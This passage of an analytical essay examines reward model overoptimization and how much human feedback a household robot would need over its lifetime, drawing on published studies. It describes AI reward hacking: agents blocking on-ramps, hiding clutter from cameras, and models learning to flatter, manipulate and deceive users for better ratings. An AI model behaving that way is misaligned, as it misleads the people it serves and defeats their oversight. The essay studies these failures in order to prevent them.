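Without a penalty on distance, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training. If a household robot followed the curve in the table and its $d$ rose by 1 a year, it would be at its best in its fifth year. In its thirteenth year it would be worse than a new robot, and after thirty years it would be far worse. A real robot wouldn't follow this schedule, because the formula describes language models that give one answer at a time. The danger for a lifelong learner is that it keeps training past the peak.

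Gao and colleagues think that ordinary noise in the proxy makes the true reward rise more slowly than the predicted reward, which lowers $\alpha$. If half the variance in the proxy's scores is noise, an agent that raises its predicted reward by 4 gains only about 2 in true reward. Such noise never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to behavior unlike anything in the training data. A proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the agent then writes answers that are far too long. A household robot's reward model might learn from ordinary messes that less clutter is better, and the robot would eventually clear away the children's half-finished jigsaw.

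The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and results for single questions are erratic. In another test, the researchers used the proxy to pick the best of many answers to the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten answers, it picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado full of debris, which had almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a below-average gold score. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

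### More labels and larger reward models

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Repeating the same labels four times did not help. Larger proxies also did better, mainly because $\beta$ shrank steadily as they grew. In the example above, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak from 1.8 to 3.1 and move it from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106, but the gold score would still fall after that.

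Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of labels. In their theory, the most true reward an agent can gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with 600 to 300,000 labels from a large reward model, and the highest gold scores followed the square root of log $M$ closely. An ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the peak were simply proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many labels would raise it by only about 40%.

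The theory also implies that $K$ should grow only as fast as log $M$. Each further unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many labels, so an agent that keeps moving away from its starting policy would soon need more labels than it could get. However, the theory assumes that people choose the pairs without knowing what the agent will do. Aouad and colleagues leave open whether fewer labels would be enough if they were about the agent's current behavior, as in the Atari experiments. They also tested ways of selecting from answers that a fixed language model had already written, not reinforcement learning.

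Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, so the larger model did not exploit the same reward model noticeably sooner. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

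*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that the same formula fits them.

### How far retraining helps

If new labels repair the reward model before the agent passes the peak, the agent can in theory start on a fresh curve. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if developers divided a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and retrained the reward model before each one:

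$$R_k(d)=k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The peak is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. With four rounds, the peak in the example rises from 1.8 to 7.2. An agent whose reward model always received new labels in time would never reach the falling part of the curve, so its true reward could keep rising. This is the strongest mathematical support for continued labeling, but it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

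In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small language models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. In each round, they collected labels on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and optimized against it. Retraining helped. In the first round, the true reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive when the policy started each round afresh. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds together worked best. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

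The results also depended heavily on where the policy started each round. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When the policy continued from where it had stopped, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues think that long optimization had made its answers too uniform for it to learn much from the improved reward model. Starting from an average of the old and new policies worked better than continuing, but runs that had overoptimized badly still didn't recover.

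A lifelong learner is like the policy that didn't recover. The family could restore the robot from a backup, but the robot would forget everything it had learned since the backup, including where the new baby sleeps. The designers could instead keep its world model and reset only its critic and actor, but none of these experiments tested that.

New labels can also come from a biased sample, as Gauthier and colleagues found when an agent's exploits dominated the next round of training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that over many rounds an agent and its evaluator may converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. If the robot learns to keep clutter out of the camera's view, later clips will show tidy rooms and the family's answers will never account for the clutter.

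### Penalties for distance

Developers of language models usually add another safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The agent then maximizes

$$\mathbb E_\pi[U]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $U$ is the proxy's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

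Keeping the KL divergence small doesn't always limit the damage either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy's reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. Their results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is light-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and heavy-tailed if that chance falls more slowly.

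Suppose the chance that an evening's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. A robot behaving normally gets an error above 10,000 on one evening in a trillion. If it learns to make this happen on one evening in a thousand, or about once every three years, its average reward rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is only 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or about 0.02, because the robot behaves as before on the other 999 evenings. With a light-tailed chance of $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence of the same change would be about 10, or 500 times as much.

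Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true value than the starting policy, despite almost no KL divergence from it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization doesn't increase true value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty lets the true value grow without limit.

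Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models for text, and both appeared to be light-tailed. Even a search for high-reward answers found only answers with modest rewards, which the starting policy was extremely unlikely to produce. This makes catastrophic Goodhart less worrying for these models, but it doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models are not independent of true value, so the behavior that a proxy overrates most also tends to be bad.

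Engineers can rule out extreme errors by limiting the learned reward to a fixed range. But a robot whose rewards can't go below −10 may treat a house fire as no worse than a broken vase. A fixed range works best when the true reward has few extremes.

### Keeping to familiar situations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually choose a proxy reward because it works for familiar behavior. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. They call the proxy hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy.

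One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to reduce everyone's travel time. With ordinary drivers, journeys are shorter when the average speed is higher. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved quickly while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

With all rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, a correlation of $r$ gives this guarantee:

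$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. It penalizes those that are rare under the base policy more heavily than the KL divergence does. If $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy gain and $\chi^2$ are both 1, then the true gain is at least 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the formula only guarantees that true reward falls by no more than 0.25.

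The usual KL penalty compares how likely two policies are to take each action in a given situation, but small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Likewise, if the household robot offers to cook only slightly more often each week, every choice looks almost normal, but after two years the teenager has stopped cooking. A penalty based on the situations the robot reaches would reflect the change.

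Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in several simulations. The table shows the true reward in three of them, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
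| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxies without a penalty made outcomes much worse in all three cases. The penalty on situations and actions prevented this and, in the diabetes simulation, performed almost as well as training on the true reward. These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward, but a family would have to choose the strength without knowing it.

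Feedback may also help make a proxy safe in this sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that maximizing its repaired reward can't produce a policy worse than the base policy.

### An agent with no trusted starting point

In comparing language models with brain-like agents, Byrnes argued that limiting how far training can move a policy from its starting point suits a model that can already write well, but would leave an agent that learns from scratch unable to do much. Such an agent starts by moving at random, so keeping it close to that policy would be safe but would prevent it from learning tasks such as folding laundry.

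*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent one that maximizes a badly specified objective might rearrange the world. Under the paper's conditions, a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still gives valuable results. The argument assumes that the objective stays fixed, though, and people who keep labeling are trying to change it before the agent becomes that capable.

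Designers could use a later copy of the robot as the trusted policy, perhaps one saved after a year of close supervision. The penalty would then discourage good changes as well as bad ones. If the family had a baby in year three, the robot would face situations that the saved copy had never met, and the guarantee for correlated proxies would no longer apply. Updating the saved copy every year would solve that problem, but the penalty would stay small for a robot that got slightly worse each year, because it would never be far from the latest copy.

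Byrnes has a more basic objection to treating the problem as overfitting. A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data, which engineers can detect by testing the network on new data. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that standard remedies, such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and weight decay (a pull toward smaller weights), won't stop an agent from exploiting its reward. If hiding toys earns reward, a critic that values hiding them will also be right on new data, because the error is in the reward.

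Penalizing the agent for its distance from a trusted policy can restrain it even when its critic is accurate, but this requires having a trusted policy.

Supporters of continued labeling can reply that Byrnes's objection treats the error in the reward as permanent. In Atari, new labels removed the exploits, and in the formula for repeated rounds each new reward model gives the agent a fresh start. This reply is convincing if the labels reflect what people want and the agent can still change. Language models trained on their users' approval cast doubt on whether the labels reflect what people want, and Wolf and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether the agent can still change.

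### When approval is the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

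More feedback of the same kind would not have fixed this, because many users liked being flattered. People who looked at the behavior as a whole complained, which prompted OpenAI to correct it. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the previous version.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get good ratings from users simulated by other language models. The trained models learned to manipulate and deceive users, for example by encouraging a harmful habit when the user wanted to hear that it was fine. When only 2% of users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by an AI judge helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

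Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, but a robot that lives with a family has years to learn what each person rewards. If a grandmother praises it whenever it lets her skip her physiotherapy exercises, it may stop reminding her to do them but keep reminding everyone else to do theirs. The reward model would correctly predict her approval. Clips of the robot with the rest of the family wouldn't reveal the problem, and new labels from her would make it worse.

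### A long run without resets

None of these experiments follows a single agent with a world model and a critic through many rounds of learning and correction without returning it to an earlier policy. Ibarz and colleagues' agents kept receiving labels, but for only 50 million steps of one game. Wolf and colleagues stopped after four rounds, and only the agents they reset reliably avoided overoptimization.

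Researchers could run the missing experiment in a simulated house where they know the true reward. An agent would learn from scratch and keep training for perhaps a hundred times as long as it took to master the housework. Every version of the agent would receive the same number of labels, but one would get them all at the start, another at a steady rate, and a third at a steady rate with a penalty for moving away from the previous year's policy. The synthetic rater would see everything in the house in half the runs and only the robot's camera view in the other half, which would help separate errors in the reward model from errors in the labels.

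The most important measurements would be how often the agent found a new exploit, how long the labels took to remove it, and how much true reward the household lost in the meantime. If exploits became rarer and caused smaller losses at a steady rate of labeling, this would be strong evidence for lifelong correction. If they became rarer but lasted longer, the agent might be finding exploits that the rater couldn't see, and the runs with a fully informed rater would show whether this was the reason. The researchers should also periodically save copies of the agent and train both old and recent copies on the latest reward model. If only the old copies improved, the agent itself would have lost the ability to recover.

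## How much human feedback a lifetime would take

Correcting a reward model throughout a robot's life takes people's time, and a family has limited time for it. The time needed depends on how many comparisons the reward model requires. The usefulness of those comparisons depends on which moments of the robot's life they cover.

### What labels have cost so far

The table compares the time people spent in earlier experiments with the experience their agents gathered. The live-score figures are for one person.

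| Experiment | Human answers | Human time | Agent's experience | Human time per hour of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated backflip, 2017 | 900 comparisons | Under 1 hour | About 70 hours | Under 1 minute |
| Atari, 2017 | 5,500 comparisons | About 5 hours | About 930 hours | About 19 seconds |
| Atari with demonstrations, 2018 | 6,800 comparisons | About 9 hours, plus 12 to 84 minutes of expert play | About 930 hours | About 40 seconds |
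| Virtual bowling, 2025 | About 600 live scores | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Virtual treasure hunt, 2025 | About 1,200 live scores | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Real arm with a pretrained reward model, 2026 | None | Resetting the scene | Up to 45 minutes | Resetting the scene |

Many robot studies have no human hours to report because a program rates the robot's behavior instead of a person. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on robots that learn from preferences does this because people cost too much. PEBBLE needed 25,000 answers to learn to open a drawer, which would have taken a person about 25 hours to give.

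Christiano and colleagues worked out the cost of one Atari run. Providing 5,000 labels at three to five seconds each took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Even free labels would only have cut the total from $61 to $25. The researchers concluded that efforts to reduce the number of labels were already bringing diminishing returns.

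The Atari agent gathered 930 hours of play in that one day, whereas a household robot that works 16 hours a day needs 58 days to gather as much. The labeling work is therefore spread over more days, but it is harder to hire out. Contractors who have read a two-sentence description can't know how much noise a particular family will tolerate, and the family may not want strangers watching its kitchen.

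More answers did not always produce a better agent. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained without demonstrations scored about 7,800 in Qbert with 3,400 answers, but 5,800 with 6,800 answers. The pattern was the same in BeamRider.

### Twenty years of comparisons

Suppose a robot works 16 hours a day for twenty years, or about 117,000 hours. If people judge 1% of that time, they see 4.2 million seconds of behavior. A pair of 1.5-second clips covers three seconds, so they make about 1.4 million comparisons. At 1,000 comparisons an hour, this takes about 1,400 hours, or 12 minutes a day. For a robot that lasts thirty years, the total is about 2,100 hours.

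A family could manage 12 minutes a day, at least for a while. At the minimum wage used in the 2017 estimate, the labor would cost about $10,000 over the twenty years.

Both Atari teams asked fewer questions as training went on, which leads to a much lower estimate. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 answers at the start and another 6,300 over 50 million steps, at a rate that halved after the first 5 million. If the robot takes 15 steps a second and people continue on that schedule, the number of answers after $T$ steps is roughly

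$$N(T)=500+2630\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T}{5{,}000{,}000}\right)$$

Over twenty years this comes to about 19,000 answers, which would take people about 26 hours at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 an hour. But they would give about 11,400 of those answers in the first year and only about 135 in the last.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 70. The higher one assumes that people need to see as much of the robot's last year as of its first, and the lower one assumes that very little changes after the first few years.

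Comparisons also carry little information. The estimate of a few hundred bits per hour from Ibarz and colleagues is easy to reconstruct. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit. If the rater makes a mistake 10% of the time, the maximum falls to

$$1+0.1\log_2 0.1+0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.53$$

An hour of feedback at 750 answers conveys about 400 bits, or less if the reward model could already predict some of the answers. At 300 bits an hour, 1,400 hours of comparisons would convey about 53 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of roughly 9,000 words.

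The reward model therefore has to get most of its information about homes and people elsewhere. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent good at a broad range of real tasks may already have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, and would then need less feedback. They also warn that even many labels may not be enough for a network that doesn't generalize as people do.

### Events that the sample misses

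Suppose a toddler crawls behind the robot just as it backs up once in every 10,000 hours. This would happen about 12 times in twenty years. If each moment has a 1% chance of appearing in a comparison, there is an 89% chance that people will never judge one of these events. The reward model could then be trained on more than a million labels without any about backing into a toddler.

Most of those labels would be for comparisons between clips of the robot wiping, folding or standing still, and many would be ties, as in the Atari games where points were rare. People would have to judge about 22% of the robot's life to have a 95% chance of seeing the toddler at least once, which would take 31,000 hours, or more than four hours a day.

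Longer events are more likely to be sampled. A danger that lasts a minute fills 40 clips, so a 1% sample would include at least one clip from about 4 of the 12 events. But many household accidents last only a second or two.

### Longer clips, faster agents and many copies

The table shows how the estimate changes with the length of the clips and the share of the robot's life that people judge.

| Assumption | Comparisons | Human hours |
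|---|---|---|
| 1% of twenty years, in 1.5-second clips | 1.4 million | 1,400 |
| 1% of twenty years, in one-minute clips | 35,000 | 1,200 |
| The falling rate used in Atari | 19,000 | 26 |
| 22% of twenty years, to catch a rare event | 31 million | 31,000 |

One-minute clips reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of 40 but hardly reduce the hours people spend on them, because they still have to watch the same amount of behavior. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains simulated robots on the preferences of teachers who may disagree, found that for a fixed number of questions, the amount of behavior each question covers matters more than which clips the software picks. This is a good reason to use longer clips when the number of questions is limited, but a weaker one when the limit is the time a family can spend watching.

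An agent that works on a computer might run much faster than a robot. At 100 times the speed, it would get through its 117,000 hours in 73 days. Judging 1% of those hours would take 19 hours a day, so one person couldn't keep up.

Many copies of the same robot would help with rare events. A million robots that each work 16 hours a day would back toward a toddler about 1,600 times a day, and a random 1% sample would include about 16 of those times. If the robots shared a reward model, their makers could collect more examples in a week than one household would produce in a century. Sharing would help much less with preferences specific to one family, such as letting its teenager cook, and any error in the shared model would affect a million homes.

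### Choosing which clips to ask about

Software can pick clips that are likely to be informative for people to compare, usually pairs on which several reward models disagree. In 2017 this method did worse than random choice in some tasks. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random because the method had not improved results and had slowed the reward model's updates. Hejna and Sadigh found that choosing by disagreement helped a simulated arm open a drawer but made no difference in some other tasks.

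Other results are more favorable to choosing uncertain pairs. In *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for these methods, agents earned more reward when the software chose uncertain pairs, even though the synthetic rater called more of those pairs ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behavior as possible worked no better than random choice. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement to choose pairs in all its experiments because this had reliably produced the best policies. In *LEMUR*, picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large brought only a modest gain.

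These results suggest that selection is worth trying, but they give no reason to expect it to cut 1,400 hours to 14. It may also work less well with people, who, unlike a program, may have to guess which of two nearly identical clips earned more reward. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found signs of a similar problem when an AI compared images. A training method that tolerates wrong labels helped only slightly, which suggests that ambiguous questions did more harm than wrong answers.

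Designers could use simple detectors to catch rare events. A robot that saved every clip containing a collision, a scream or the sound of breaking china could show the family all 12 near misses with the toddler, provided each one set off a detector. The family could compare them in about a minute. But designers have to guess in advance which signals matter, and a change such as a teenager giving up cooking wouldn't set off any detector.

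### Pretrained rewards and AI labelers

Reusing what a reward model has learned on other tasks saves more feedback. Hejna and Sadigh's pretrained model did as well as PEBBLE with a twentieth of the answers, and in three tasks it did nearly as well with a fortieth. In Atari games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 5 human comparisons to teach a real robot arm to lift a banana and 10 to teach it to open a drawer. Software labeled another 2,000 or 3,000 pairs. The researchers also had to record 50 attempts at each task by steering the arm from a keyboard, so the comparisons were only a small part of the human work.

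Researchers measured these savings on single tasks that resembled earlier ones. A 95% saving across a whole lifetime would reduce the 1,400 hours to 70, but a reward model can't learn about toddlers from tasks with drawers and windows.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, combined a cheap labeler with a reliable one. The cheap one is a network that measures how well an image matches a sentence such as "open the door". It prefers the clip whose frames match better overall. The software then checks each of its answers against the reward model's prediction:

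- If the two are close enough, the software keeps the answer.
- If the reward model gives the answer less than about a one in a thousand chance, the software reverses it.
- If the case falls in between, the software may send it to the reliable labeler, which can be a person or a large vision-language model.

On simulated tasks with doors, drawers and windows, sending the uncertain pairs to the reliable labeler cut the number of reliable answers needed by 50% to 80%. Reusing the adapted network on a related task increased the reduction to 75% to 90%. The less reliable labeler failed when used alone. Sending random pairs to the reliable labeler worked reasonably well, but not as well as sending the uncertain ones.

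The rule for reversing answers could be dangerous in a robot that keeps encountering new situations. If the reward model is confidently wrong about one of them, the software will reverse a correct answer and train on the result. The cheap labeler also needs continued correction. When Ghosh and colleagues stopped adapting it to the reliable answers, the robot's success rate rose at first and later fell.

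AI labelers differ greatly in speed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the vision-language model in these experiments, took about five seconds per question, at least as long as the contractors took in 2017, although many copies can work at once. The faster network took less than a hundredth of a second per question and could make all 1.4 million comparisons in about three and a half hours.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested how accurate an AI labeler has to be by replacing it with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Agents learned faster when the labels were more accurate, and labels that were wrong more than half the time encouraged them to avoid the goal. Training with the AI's imperfect labels still worked better than training without them. However, these agents also received a true reward for finishing the task, and the learned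 signal only gave them hints along the way. An agent driven only by a learned reward has no true reward to correct for errors in the learned one.

The program's mistakes were random, so more labels would tend to average them out, but an AI labeler may make the same mistake every time. The general-purpose models that missed most setbacks in robot videos would probably still miss most of them after a million labels. People could check 1% of the AI's 1.4 million answers in 14 hours. They would probably find its common mistakes, but not one that affects only 12 moments in twenty years.

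### How often toddlers are corrected

Children also learn from limited feedback, and psychologists have counted some of it. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) reports on 72 home visits to 26 families in the western United States, when the children were 14, 19 and 24 months old. Mothers stepped in 10.3 times an hour on average. Of these interventions, 56% concerned mess or inconvenience, 38% the child's own safety, and 6% harm to others. A mother therefore corrected her child for hurting someone about once every hour and a half.

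Over 117,000 hours, the same rate would give 1.2 million corrections, coincidentally close to the robot's 1.4 million comparisons. The extrapolation is weak because every visit included a mealtime, the mother, and an older brother or sister, and because people generally correct ten-year-olds less often than toddlers. *The education word gap emerges by 18months* describes a famous extrapolation with the same risk. The claim that American children from poor families hear 30 million fewer words by age four was based on one hour of recording a month in 42 Kansas homes, only six of which belonged to families on welfare.

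Approval is harder to count. In *Antecedents and Consequences of Child Externalizing Problems*, parents praised their children in about 5% of the observation intervals during play that the parent led, and slightly less often just after the child disobeyed. These play sessions were arranged, so the figures don't measure how much approval a child gets in an ordinary day.

Even an accurate count would be hard to apply to a robot, because a mother's correction contains much more information than a choice between clips. The mothers Dahl studied gave a reason in 41% of the situations, for example that hitting would hurt the child's sister. They also tended to step in early, and the child had already completed a forbidden act in only 7% of the safety situations. Finally, they responded to important moments, while a random sample of a robot's day would be mostly unimportant.

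Children also have innate drives, which in Byrnes's account let people reward themselves when nobody else responds. Ten corrections an hour might therefore be far too few for a robot without such drives, or more than enough for one that already understands a sentence like "not while the baby is asleep".

### Counting the answers each change needs

A lifetime budget can be written as

$$N=N_0+n\,k\,Y$$

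where $N_0$ is the number of answers the robot needs before it starts work, $n$ is the number of new situations and wishes that arise each year, $k$ is the number of answers each of them takes, and $Y$ is the number of years. Suppose $N_0$ is 6,800, as in Atari, and 50 new things come up each year for twenty years. If $k$ is 10, people give about 17,000 answers, which takes 17 hours. If $k$ is 1,000, they need about 1,000 hours. If every change takes as many answers as PEBBLE's drawer, they need 25,000 hours.

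It would therefore be most useful to measure $k$, using ordinary people as raters and a robot that has already learned a great deal. Researchers could put the robot in a test apartment and introduce 100 changes one after another, such as a stair gate, a guest with a walking frame, or a rule against vacuuming during homework. After each change, people would compare clips until the robot behaved well in related situations that they had not judged. The researchers would count the comparisons and the minutes people spent on them, and retest the earlier changes to check whether the robot had forgotten them. To estimate $n$, several hundred families could keep diaries for a year of everything they would have wanted to teach a robot.

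The researchers would have to stage the rare dangers, perhaps with a doll in place of the toddler. To be 95% sure that the robot fails in fewer than 1% of such events, they would need to stage about 300 in a row without a failure, which is 25 times as many as one household would see in twenty years.

If $k$ stayed below 100 answers for both ordinary changes and staged dangers, a family could teach the robot for twenty years in little more than 100 hours. If only the dangers took thousands of answers, manufacturers could collect those answers from many homes, and the family would only have to teach its own wishes. But if $k$ kept rising from one change to the next, the reward model would be losing its ability to learn, and more labeling would only delay the time when the family could no longer correct the model.
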